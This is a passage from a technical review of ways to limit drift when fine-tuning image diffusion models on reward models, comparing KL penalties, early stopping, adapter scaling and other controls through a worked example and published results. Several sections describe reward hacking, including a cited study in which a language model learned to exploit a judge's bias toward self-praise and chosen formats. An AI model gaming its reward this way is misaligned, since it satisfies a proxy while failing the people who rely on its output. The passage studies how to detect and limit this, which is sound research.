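Fu and colleagues report two runs with the same $\beta$ but learning rates 100 times apart. One ruined the model and the other barely changed it. They conclude that plain Diffusion-DPO tends towards one of these extremes on large models of this type, but they report no learning rates in between, where a useful setting may lie.

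The settings are also hard to vary separately. Li and colleagues point out that $\bar\beta$ multiplies the whole gradient as well as controlling how quickly it fades, and that existing methods use tiny learning rates and gradient clipping to stay stable. *Diffusion-RPO* sets its learning rate for preference training to

$$\frac{2000}{\beta} \times 2.048 \times 10^{-8}$$

which keeps the product of $\beta$ and the learning rate constant. Under plain gradient descent, the first updates would then be equally large for every $\beta$. AdamW already cancels most of the gradient's scale, so raising $\beta$ from 2,000 to 5,000 under this rule also makes each update about 2.5 times smaller. Some of the stability that seems to come from a larger $\beta$ may really come from the lower learning rate. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses a better design for separating the two, a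 grid of learning rates and $\beta$ values, though for language models.

Even published learning rates can be misleading. *Towards General Preference Alignment* reports a rate of $10^{-8}$ and says it scales this by the effective batch size. If that means multiplying by its 2,048 pairs, the actual rate is about 0.00002. Over 2,000 Adam updates, a weight could move by at most roughly 0.00002 at the unscaled rate and 0.04 at the scaled rate.

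More steps also change which pairs contribute most to the gradient. At 2,048 pairs per step, 2,000 steps make between four and five passes over Pick-a-Pic v2's roughly 900,000 pairs. As the gradient shrinks on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, a larger share comes from pairs where the model disagrees with the person's choice. At $u = -2$, the factor $\sigma(-u)$ is 0.88, higher than at the start of training. Some of these pairs are difficult, and others are carelessly labeled.

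Li and colleagues consider the fading harmful because the model stops refining details too early. They replace the sigmoid with a straight line, $0.5 - 0.2u$, and never let the factor fall below a small positive constant. The line alone would reach zero at $u = 2.5$, where the sigmoid is still at 0.076, so the constant keeps training going after the model has learned a preference. They also let the reference follow a slow average of the current model. Both changes loosen the original loss's limits on drift, so the choice of when to stop matters more.

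The gap between the two errors is a poor guide for that choice, since it kept widening in Fu and colleagues' runs while the images got worse. They recommend watching the preferred image's error and strengthening the safeguard if it rises. A developer can also track this error on pairs kept out of training and stop when it starts to rise. To detect drift on images outside the dataset, the developer still has to generate new samples and compare the two models on them.

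## A worked example: equal drift, different results

A KL penalty, early stopping and adapter scaling all keep a model near its base, so a fair comparison has to let the model drift equally far under each. Image models are too complicated for an exact comparison, so this example uses a model with two trainable numbers. It does not come from a published paper, but its figures follow from a few short formulas that readers can check with a calculator.

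### Setting three controls to the same KL

The model generates points in the plane, $x = (\theta_1, \theta_2) + z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. Training moves only the mean, which starts at $(0,0)$. Up to a constant, the expected score from the reward model (the proxy) is

$$J(\theta) = -\tfrac12\big[(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 0.1\,(\theta_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

and the drift is

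$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\big(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2\big)$$

The proxy reward peaks at $(1,1)$. Its curvature is 1 along $\theta_1$ and 0.1 along $\theta_2$, so gradient flow learns $\theta_1$ ten times faster.

An explicit penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ moves each coordinate a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of the way to the peak, where $h$ is the curvature. This gives $(0.909, 0.500)$, at a KL of 0.538 nats. Gradient flow covers a fraction $1 - e^{-h\tau}$ and reaches the same KL at a training time of $\tau \approx 4.05$. The rule of thumb $\tau = 1/\lambda = 10$ would give a KL of 0.70, so it does not equalize drift. Scaling starts from the fully trained model at $(1,1)$ and multiplies both coordinates by $\alpha$. The KL is then $\alpha^2$, so matching the other two methods requires $\alpha \approx 0.734$.

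The table lists how far each model falls short of the best possible reward, first on the proxy and then on two versions of what people might really want. Both versions have the same curvatures as the proxy, but one peaks at $(1,0)$ and the other at $(0,1)$. The weights are those of the squared penalties on $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that would produce the same mean.

| Model | Mean | Weights | Shortfall on the proxy | If the true peak is (1, 0) | If the true peak is (0, 1) |
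|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0, 0) | – | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| KL penalty | (0.909, 0.500) | 0.100, 0.100 | **0.0166** | 0.0166 | 0.426 |
| Stopped early | (0.983, 0.333) | 0.018, 0.200 | 0.0224 | **0.0057** | 0.505 |
| Scaled down | (0.734, 0.734) | 0.363, 0.036 | 0.0390 | 0.0624 | **0.273** |
| Fully trained | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 |

Bold marks the best of the three models whose KL is 0.538. The weights for stopping come from the formula $h/(e^{h\tau}-1)$, which Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove for least-squares regression in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. The weights for scaling come from Jena and colleagues' Lemma 2.

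### Why the penalty has the highest proxy reward

All three means lie on a circle of radius 1.04 around the base model. The penalized mean has the highest proxy reward on that circle because, as with the tilted optimum, a point with higher reward at the same KL would also have a higher value of $J - 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}$.

The weights in the table show where the other two controls lose reward. A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises the reward at a rate of $h_i(1-\theta_i)$ and the KL at a rate of $\theta_i$, so the reward gained per nat of drift is $h_i(1-\theta_i)/\theta_i$. For the penalized model, this ratio is 0.1 in both directions. For the stopped model, it is 0.018 along $\theta_1$ and 0.200 along $\theta_2$, so decreasing $\theta_1$ slightly and increasing $\theta_2$ could raise the reward without increasing the KL. The scaled model could gain reward from the opposite change.

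For models that can represent any distribution, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the tilted optimum has a higher reward than any other distribution within the same KL budget. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) notes that the tilt strength is the value at which the KL equals the budget. Choosing a budget therefore amounts to choosing $\lambda$.

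If the spread could change too, the tilted optimum at $\lambda = 0.1$ would have the same mean but smaller variances, 1/11 and 1/2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a model can represent only some distributions, maximizing the penalized objective selects the one with the smallest KL divergence to the tilted optimum. In this example, that distribution is the Gaussian with the same mean and variance 1.

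Yang and colleagues also prove that a model whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best at the same KL is within $\varepsilon/\lambda$ nats of the optimum. The stopped model's reward is 0.0058 lower than the penalized model's, so the bound is 0.058 nats, and the actual KL between them is 0.017 nats. The two models score almost the same on the proxy, but one can score much higher than the other on the true reward.

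### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose people want $\theta_1$ to increase and $\theta_2$ to stay at 0. The proxy's error then lies in the slow direction, and early stopping leaves a shortfall about a third as large as the penalty's. Scaling down leaves a shortfall of 0.0624, which is worse than the 0.050 with no control, because it loses more real improvement than it gains by undoing the error.

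If people want $\theta_2$ to increase and $\theta_1$ to stay at 0, the error lies in the fast direction and scaling has the smallest shortfall. But the base model's shortfall was only 0.050, so all three controls leave the model much worse than it was before training. The stopped run is slightly worse than the fully trained one because it has learned nearly all of the error and only a third of the improvement.

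At equal drift, an implicit control can therefore beat an exactly solved KL penalty only on the true objective. Early stopping can do so when the proxy's errors lie in directions the model learns slowly, and LoRA scaling can do so when they lie in directions the model learns quickly.

The ranking can change even when the proxy is only partly wrong. If the true peak is at $(1, b)$, early stopping beats the penalty once $b$ is below about 0.66. If it is at $(a, 1)$, scaling beats the penalty once $a$ is below about 0.87. At $b = 0.66$, the penalty still has the higher proxy reward, but the two models have equal true reward. This matches what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in language models, where the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score at a given KL.

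They also warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimized a model. Some changes add KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. But the ranking here does not depend on matching the KL. With the true peak at $(1,0)$ and each control at its best setting, the shortfalls are 0.0046 for stopping, 0.0160 for the penalty and 0.0455 for scaling. With the peak at $(0,1)$, scaling by 0.09 lowers the base model's shortfall from 0.050 to 0.0455, while the best penalty and the best stopping time barely improve on the base model.

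The example also assumes that $\theta_2$ has as little effect on the true reward as on the proxy. But a reward model may give a slightly higher score to something that people strongly dislike. If the true curvature along $\theta_2$ is 1 and the true peak is at $(1,0)$, the shortfalls at equal KL rise to 0.129 for the penalty, 0.056 for stopping and 0.305 for scaling.

In experiments on language models, too, runs can match on one measure and differ on another. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two runs, one with a KL weight of 0.06 and a fixed reference, the other with a KL weight of 0.3 and a reference replaced every 200 steps. In theory, five replacements allow the same total tilt, since 0.3/5 = 0.06. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher in the run with replacements.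 *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which is what adapter scaling does, gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than KL penalties of 0.05 to 0.2. This is consistent with the optimality of the KL penalty, which concerns proxy reward at a given KL, not forgetting.

### Which errors suit which control

One can work out the pattern of errors that suits each control. Suppose the true peak lies at a random distance from the base model, with mean 0 and variance $S$ in every direction, and the proxy's peak is off by an independent error with mean 0 and variance $V_i$ in direction $i$. Moving a fraction $f$ of the way to the proxy's peak gives an expected squared distance from the true peak of

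$$(1-f)^2 S + f^2 V_i$$

which is smallest at $f = S/(S+V_i)$. Uniform scaling is therefore ideal if the errors are equally large in all directions. A squared penalty is ideal if $V_i$ is proportional to $1/h_i$, and stopping is ideal if $V_i$ is proportional to $1/(e^{h_i\tau}-1)$, which is almost zero in steep directions.

Noise in ordinary least-squares regression produces errors proportional to $1/h_i$. For that case, Ali and colleagues prove that the average error of optimally tuned early stopping is at least that of the best squared penalty and at most 1.22 times as large.

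A reward model's errors need not follow any such pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model judge known biases by adding a bonus for a chosen feature, and measured quality by the score without the bonus. On an instruction-following dataset, the trained model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at around step 116, one for a particular format at step 301, and one for self-praise at step 478, but it never learned to exploit one for phrases of blessing.

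Across six such runs, exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature had appeared more often in good answers during the first 60 steps. This is a problem for early stopping, because the earliest exploits are those most closely tied to real improvement. The timing depends on the reward in image models too. Liang and colleagues report that hacking can begin very early in training on GenEval, and *Pref-GRPO* found that it began sooner with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward.

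The direction of the updates might reveal when a run starts to learn something new. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared each run's main update direction at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in one that hacked its reward. The gradient also turns in the two-parameter example, from 6° off the $\theta_1$ axis at the start to 75° at $\tau = 4.05$. But it turns the same way whether $\theta_2$ is an error or an improvement, so a developer can use a turn only as a sign to look more closely.

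Finding the proxy's errors takes human labels, and it matters which outputs people label. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a case in which good outputs get a score of 0 from both people and the proxy, while bad outputs have a true score of −1 but a positive proxy score. Suppose the base model produces bad outputs 1% of the time and the proxy gives them +1. The proxy's mean squared error on the base model's samples is then only 0.04, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the exact KL-penalized optimum produces bad outputs 99.6% of the time.

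Labels on the base model's samples would mostly miss this error. Dandapanthula and colleagues label samples from a distribution that covers the models that training might plausibly reach, for example by filtering the outputs of a model already trained on the proxy. In their experiments with clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the proxy with these labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the base model's outputs did not.

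### Truncation, and what the example leaves out

Truncating the reward gradient has no fixed place in this ranking because it changes the direction of training. If truncation cut the gradient along $\theta_1$ to a tenth of its size, both coordinates would move at the same speed and the run would reach a KL of 0.538 at $(0.734, 0.734)$, the same point as scaling. If it removed the gradient along $\theta_2$, the run would head for $(1,0)$, which is ideal or the worst available choice, depending on what people want.

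The advantage of stopping in the table also depends on using plain gradient descent. In the extreme case of Adam described earlier, where every weight moves by the learning rate at each update, a stopped run would follow the diagonal and end at the scaled solution.

The example's reward has a single smooth peak, unlike real rewards. With several peaks, a stopped run may be heading for a different peak from the penalized one, and scaling down the LoRA update may take the model through a region that is worse than both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The example also gives each feature its own parameter, whereas a denoiser uses the same weights for every prompt and sampling step. A change that improves one prompt can be an error on another, so the split between fast and slow directions need not match the split between improvements and exploits. The example also fixes the proxy's error,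 which more preference data would reduce. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, going from 10,000 to a million raises the budget by about half.

A single Gaussian with a fixed spread cannot lose diversity, so the table covers exploitation of the reward model but not diversity collapse. Studying collapse requires a base model with several clusters, such as the Gaussian mixture that He et al. used to test whether their method could find more than one high-reward cluster.

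The penalty is guaranteed to lead on the proxy only if, in addition, the KL is exact and the optimization problem is fully solved. Jena and colleagues replaced the KL with an upper bound and passed the penalty's gradient through only the last $K$ sampling steps, so their penalized runs might not reach the frontier. Yang and colleagues point out that even best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ outputs from the base model and keeps the highest-scoring one, often has a higher reward at the same KL than models trained with more sophisticated methods.

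## Measured comparisons of reward against drift

Published comparisons on real models disagree about which control works best. Clark and colleagues (2023) found that scaling the adapter worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. Jena and colleagues (2024) found that scaling worked better than the penalty on models trained on PickScore but worse on models trained on HPSv2. Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, found that adding a squared penalty gave much better images than the adapter alone. The studies penalized different parts of the sampling chain and measured drift differently, which could account for much of the disagreement.

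### Training on one reward and judging by another

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and judged the results by PickScore. To test scaling, they multiplied the trained adapter by factors below 1. To test early stopping, they scored checkpoints from along the training run. For the KL penalty, they trained several more models, each with a different weight on

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_1, c, 1) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_1, c, 1)\|^2$$

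which is the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions at the last denoising step. Scaling gave the best PickScore results for the HPSv2 reward it kept. They published the comparison as a plot without a table, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

Applying the KL penalty only to the last step puts it at a disadvantage. Little noise is left by then, so the last noise prediction has very little effect on the finished image. The early predictions determine the composition, and the penalty restrains them only indirectly, through the weights that all the steps share.

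In the earlier example of a sampler that multiplies its input by 0.95 at each of 50 steps, such a penalty is weakest at the end of the chain, when the collapse is most severe. The last step contributes less than a thousandth of the summed squared differences from the base sampler, because the values have almost no spread left by then.

Early stopping may have had a smaller disadvantage, in that evenly spaced checkpoints would leave few points in the low-drift part of the run. After the first 100 steps, the learning rate fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the step count, so about half of the movement that Adam could make in 10,000 steps was possible within the first 2,800.

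PickScore is also a weak check here, because it and HPSv2 share the same pretrained network, OpenCLIP-H. A control that preserves an exploit of both rewards can therefore score well on PickScore. Clark and colleagues didn't report the reverse test for these controls, training on PickScore and evaluating with HPSv2. They also didn't measure variety in this comparison.

### Reward against variety on two base models

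Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2. They compared a KL penalty, adapter scaling and annealed guidance, which uses the base model early in sampling and the fine-tuned model late. They did not test early stopping.

Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. Each weight needed its own four-hour training run on eight H100 GPUs, so the sweep took 256 GPU-hours. LoRA scaling and annealed guidance reuse a single trained adapter, so trying another setting takes only the time to generate test images. They put this at under half an hour for PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 test prompts.

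When trained on PickScore, SDXL made high-quality images at a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. An exact penalty would pull the model back to the base model as $\lambda$ grew, and the base model makes reasonable pictures, so the breakdown must come from the training procedure. Image size doesn't explain the difference between the two models. SDXL's images have four times as many pixels, so a penalty summed over the whole image would usually be stronger for SDXL at the same $\lambda$, yet SDXL worked at the larger values.

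The smallest weight in the sweep was 0.1, so the best weight for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may lie below it. If so, the penalty's frontier on that model is missing its best points.

For the frontiers, Jena and colleagues measured the training reward on PartiPrompts and HPSv2's test prompts, and variety on 2,000 images from a separate set of prompts. On the models trained on PickScore, annealed guidance had the best trade-off by FID, recall and spectral distance. LoRA scaling was competitive on FID but had lower recall and a higher spectral distance, especially on SDXL.

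A model can do well on FID and badly on spectral distance, as a case with one image feature shows. With means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2, \qquad \mathrm{SD} = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)^2$$

Suppose the base model's outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and full fine-tuning moves these to 2 and 0.1. Scaling the change by half gives 1 and 0.55, while a control that protects variety better might give 1.1 and 0.9. These two invented models have almost the same FID from the base model, at 1.20 and 1.22, but their spectral distances are 0.49 and 0.04. Scaling can bring the average style back towards the base model and still leave much of the variety lost.

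The spectral distance also has problems. The description suggests that all 2,000 images go into one covariance matrix. If so, the spread includes differences between prompts, and a model that drew only one picture per prompt would still show spread because a gecko in a conductor's hat differs from a laptop screen. Jena and colleagues also define a version that compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues. With 2,000 images and 2,048 features, at least 49 eigenvalues are zero and have no logarithm, so the result depends on how the software handles them.

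On models trained on HPSv2, annealed guidance had a smaller lead, and the KL penalty did better than LoRA scaling, whereas it had done worse on PickScore. If the KL-penalized objective is solved exactly, no other model with the same KL can have a higher training reward. Scaling could therefore win on PickScore only if the penalized runs fell short of that optimum or the three drift measures ranked the models differently from KL.

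The penalized runs probably fell short. Jena and colleagues trained with $K = 1$, so only the last step's term in their penalty affected training, and that term had the same weakness as the one Clark and colleagues used.

Both groups trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and reached opposite conclusions about scaling, but they used different measures. Jena and colleagues compared HPSv2 scores with variety, while Clark and colleagues looked at how much of the gain also appeared in PickScore. A penalized model could keep more variety at a given HPSv2 score and still do worse on PickScore. Similarly, in the two-parameter example, the penalty achieved the highest proxy reward, while another control achieved the highest true reward.

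Jena and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity between images and prompts, which was not a training reward. The unregularized models consistently scored below the base model. Annealed guidance scored higher than scaling on PartiPrompts and on three of the four groups of HPSv2 prompts. It scored lower on the fourth group, prompts for photographs, because reward training had made the images look more like cartoons and annealed guidance kept more of that style.

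The user study collected more than 1,500 votes from 36 participants. People preferred annealed guidance for both diversity and quality, and it did no worse on agreement with the prompt. These preferences were consistent across both base models and both rewards, and changed little when each participant was weighted equally. However, every comparison was with unregularized DRaFT. Scaling or a KL penalty might also have beaten a model that had lost so much variety, so the study doesn't show that people prefer annealed guidance to either.

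### A penalty on distributions in distilled models

Jacq and colleagues studied models distilled to generate ImageNet images in two or eight steps. Their eight-step model had an FID of 1.26 at 64×64 pixels, close to the 1.19 of the slower model it was distilled from.

Their method keeps a frozen copy of the distilled model as a reference. During reward training, the model turns a noisy picture into a clean guess $\hat{x}_0$, and the method adds some noise back to get $x_s$. A helper network predicts $m_\theta(x_s)$, the average clean picture that the current model would produce given $x_s$, and a frozen network predicts the reference's average, $m_{\text{ref}}(x_s)$. Training descends along

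$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top}\Big(m_\theta(x_s) - m_{\text{ref}}(x_s) - w\,\nabla r(\hat{x}_0)\Big)\right]$$

where $w$ is the weight of the reward. If the model's pictures have become too red on average, the difference between the predictions pushes them back. An individual picture can still change if others balance it, whereas a squared penalty charges for every change in the model's output. When the two averages agree everywhere, the model and the reference generate the same distribution.

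The full method adds a squared penalty with a weight of $w/2$. Dividing the loss by $w$ leaves

$$-r + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{squared}} + \tfrac{1}{w}L_{\text{matching}}$$

so varying $w$ changes how strongly the distribution-matching penalty acts relative to the reward, while the squared penalty keeps a fixed weight.

Jacq and colleagues compared this method with DRaFT and with the noise hypernetworks of Eyring and colleagues, using eight steps for small images and two for 512 by 512 pixel images. The method had a better reward-FID frontier in every setting. For DRaFT, they first varied a coefficient on the LoRA adapter, then fixed the best value and varied a squared penalty. Adding the penalty gave much better images than LoRA alone.

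This is evidence for combining scaling with a penalty, but not for replacing scaling with a penalty, because the better version of DRaFT used both. Adding a second control can hardly make the best result worse if its weight can be close to zero, so the evidence for combining them is that the improvement was large.

The rewards were also much simpler than human-preference scores. Two were based on pixels, with one favoring images close to black and white and the other favoring smooth images. A third measured CLIP similarity to a word such as "red", and the last was the Inception Score. The Inception Score and FID both rely on the Inception classifier, so the reward and the quality measure can share errors on the Inception Score frontier.

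Each frontier also includes some early stopping. Jacq and colleagues evaluated each run every 2,500 steps, up to 10,000, and kept the best combinations of reward and FID across all penalty weights and checkpoints. This is a sensible way to use the methods, but it doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of choosing the checkpoint.

When the two penalties were tested separately on the small images, distribution matching did better on the pixel rewards and the squared penalty did better on similarity to "red". The combination stayed close to the better of the two on these rewards and beat both on the Inception Score. The best penalty therefore depends on the reward, even with the same base model and sampler.

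A squared penalty can itself reduce diversity when the model's output is random. For two independent outputs $a$ and $b$ from the same noisy picture,

$$\mathbb{E}\|a-b\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a) + \mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(b) + \|\mathbb{E}a - \mathbb{E}b\|^2$$

Suppose each output is a single number with variance 1 and the means are equal. The penalty is 2 even though the two distributions are identical, and it falls to 1 if the fine-tuned model always gives the mean. Jacq and colleagues say their own model avoids this problem because its randomness within a step comes only from dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random.

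Truncation also had a different effect in the two-step model. With the gradient cut to the last step, DRaFT changed fine detail but not the content of the image. An image of a bullfinch still showed a bullfinch, but gained red shadows that raised its similarity to "red". With a gradient through both steps, DRaFT coloured everything red. Truncation therefore preserved the composition, unlike in the 50-step experiments, but did not prevent reward hacking. It probably preserved the composition because the noise levels of the two steps are so far apart that the network can change its behaviour at one without changing it at the other.

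In a separate experiment, Jacq and colleagues trained a weather model on a reward that scores two forecasts together. For forecasts $a$ and $b$ of a temperature that turns out to be $y$, the error is

$$\tfrac12\big(|a-y| + |b-y|\big) - \tfrac12|a-b|$$

If the temperature is 10°, two forecasts of 12° have an error of 2, while forecasts of 8° and 12° have an error of 0, so repeating a forecast is not always optimal. Distillation had left the forecasts too similar, and training on this reward greatly improved their spread. The method doesn't transfer directly to images, because a prompt has no measured outcome to compare the pictures with. Still, the result confirms that a reward for a set of samples can increase variety.

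### Different gradients on the same motion model

Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *EasyTune*, compared several ways of computing the reward gradient on a diffusion model that generates human motion from text. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of 256 and the same gradient clipping throughout. Retrieval accuracy is how often an evaluation model ranks the correct description first for a generated motion:

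| Model | Retrieval accuracy | FID | Diversity | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real motions | 0.511 | 0.002 | 9.503 | – |
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.473 | 9.724 | 15.21 |
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 0.528 | 0.241 | 10.189 | 22.10 |
| DRaFT, $K = 10$ | 0.565 | 0.195 | 9.851 | 26.56 |
| DRaFT, $K = 50$ | 0.528 | 0.197 | 9.641 | 37.32 |
| AlignProp | 0.560 | 0.266 | 9.877 | 30.40 |
| EasyTune | 0.581 | 0.132 | 9.465 | 22.10 |

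The FID here compares generated motions with real ones. It fell for every method, so reward training made the motions more realistic by this measure. This is less surprising than it would be for images, because the reward model learned to prefer the real motion for each description over a wrong one. A low FID in this table does not mean a model stayed close to its base.

ReFL and full DRaFT have the same retrieval accuracy, which makes them easier to compare. Full DRaFT had a better FID, and its diversity differed from the base model's by 0.083, compared with 0.465 for ReFL. This suggests that backpropagating through the whole chain can cause less unwanted change at the same level of alignment. But the difference may not come from truncation, because ReFL also scores unfinished motions. Retrieval accuracy was also not the training reward.

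DRaFT reached higher accuracy with $K = 10$ than with $K = 50$, at a nearly identical FID, so the table doesn't support using the longest possible gradient either. Tan and colleagues found that the Jacobians between steps shrank towards zero during training, which left the early steps with almost no signal. In Clark and colleagues' image models, gradients grew with $K$ instead. The best truncation length may therefore differ between models for reasons largely unrelated to drift.

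The diversity score compares motions for different descriptions, so it could miss a model that generates the same motion every time it is given the same description. Tan and colleagues list early stopping, LoRA and a KL penalty as existing remedies for reward hacking, and say that users can combine them with EasyTune. In their user study, alignment, fidelity and coherence improved after fine-tuning, which is some evidence that the gains did not come only from exploiting the reward.

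### The controls side by side

The costs in this table assume the developer has already trained one model. "Test images" means generating and scoring new images without further training.

| Control | What it limits | When one sets it | Cost per extra setting | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Divergence from the base model, at the steps it covers | Before training | Another training run | The best weight varies widely between models |
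| Early stopping | How far the weights can move | After training, from saved checkpoints | Test images | It can cut off useful learning that comes late |
| Adapter scaling | The adapter's strength at every sampling step | At sampling time | Test images | Variety can stay low even when FID recovers |
| Annealed guidance | The adapter's strength in early sampling steps | At sampling time | Test images, with two model calls at most steps | It rarely corrects the number or position of objects |
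| Truncation length $K$ | Which steps receive a reward gradient | Before training | Another training run | Models can collapse even at $K = 1$ |
| Diffusion-DPO's $\beta$ | How far the errors on a pair move apart | Before training | Another training run | Both images can become harder to denoise |
| Distribution matching | Differences between average predictions | Before training | Another run with a helper network | A squared penalty can do better on some rewards |

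A control that takes little compute to adjust has a practical advantage that a frontier doesn't show. Jena and colleagues needed 256 GPU-hours to try eight penalty weights. With the same compute, a developer could train eight models without a penalty, perhaps with different rewards or learning rates, and try many adapter scales on each. If a KL penalty gives only slightly better images, the extra runs may help more than the penalty.

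### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how much of the sampling chain the penalty covered. Clark and colleagues penalized one step out of 50, and Jena and colleagues in effect penalized one out of 25. For the penalties in their own method, Jacq and colleagues drew noise levels at random from the whole range. They may have applied DRaFT's penalty only at the last step, but that step was half of their two-step chain. These results are consistent with a squared penalty working better when it covers more of the chain, but no study varied the coverage while keeping the model and reward fixed.

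Distillation also changes the effect of LoRA scaling. In a 50-step sampler, each call to the denoiser makes a small correction, and later calls can repair some of the errors that a scaled adapter introduces. In a two-step sampler, only one call remains after the first to repair them. That may be why LoRA alone did so poorly in the distilled models, although those experiments differed from the earlier ones in more than the number of steps.

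The studies also differed in whether they judged the models by a held-out reward, by distance from the base model's images, or by FID alone. A control can therefore rank first on every training reward in one study and still lose in another that uses a different measure.

Results on newer flow models don't settle the matter. The Flow-GRPO paper and *Explicit Critic Guidance* disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking or only delays it. The tables from He and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues mostly give the endpoints of runs with a few chosen settings, and the method with the best endpoint may not have the best results at every level of drift.

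### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use one base model, one training reward and one gradient method throughout. The first run would have no penalty, with checkpoints saved at close intervals, particularly early on. Scaling the LoRA update at several of these checkpoints, not just the last, would show whether early stopping and scaling work better together. The penalized runs would cover every sampling step and continue until the reward levelled off. Their penalty weights would have to range from too small to matter to large enough to keep the model almost unchanged.

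All these controls produce a noise prediction at each sampling step, so DPOK's upper bound on the KL can apply to each of them when the sampler is stochastic. The bound would compare the base model's predictions with those the sampler uses, on noisy images from that sampler. For annealed guidance, the difference is $1 - \gamma(t)$ times the difference between the fine-tuned and base predictions. Halfway through sampling with $p = 2$, this reduces the squared difference to one sixteenth of what the full adapter would give on the same noisy image. The test should also measure variety directly, separately for each prompt.

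The held-out reward should not come from the same pretrained network as the training reward. Researchers should also compare the controls with one another at equal KL, since an unregularized model is too weak a baseline, and use several images per prompt. They should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show whether the gaps between the curves are larger than the variation between training runs.

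Such a test could settle the dispute about early stopping for the model and reward it used. If stopped and penalized models had the same held-out reward and variety at every level of KL, the penalty would offer no advantage over a saved checkpoint. If the penalized models did better only on the training reward, the penalty would be improving the proxy without improving what people see. If human judges preferred the penalized models at equal KL, that would be a reason to do the extra training runs.
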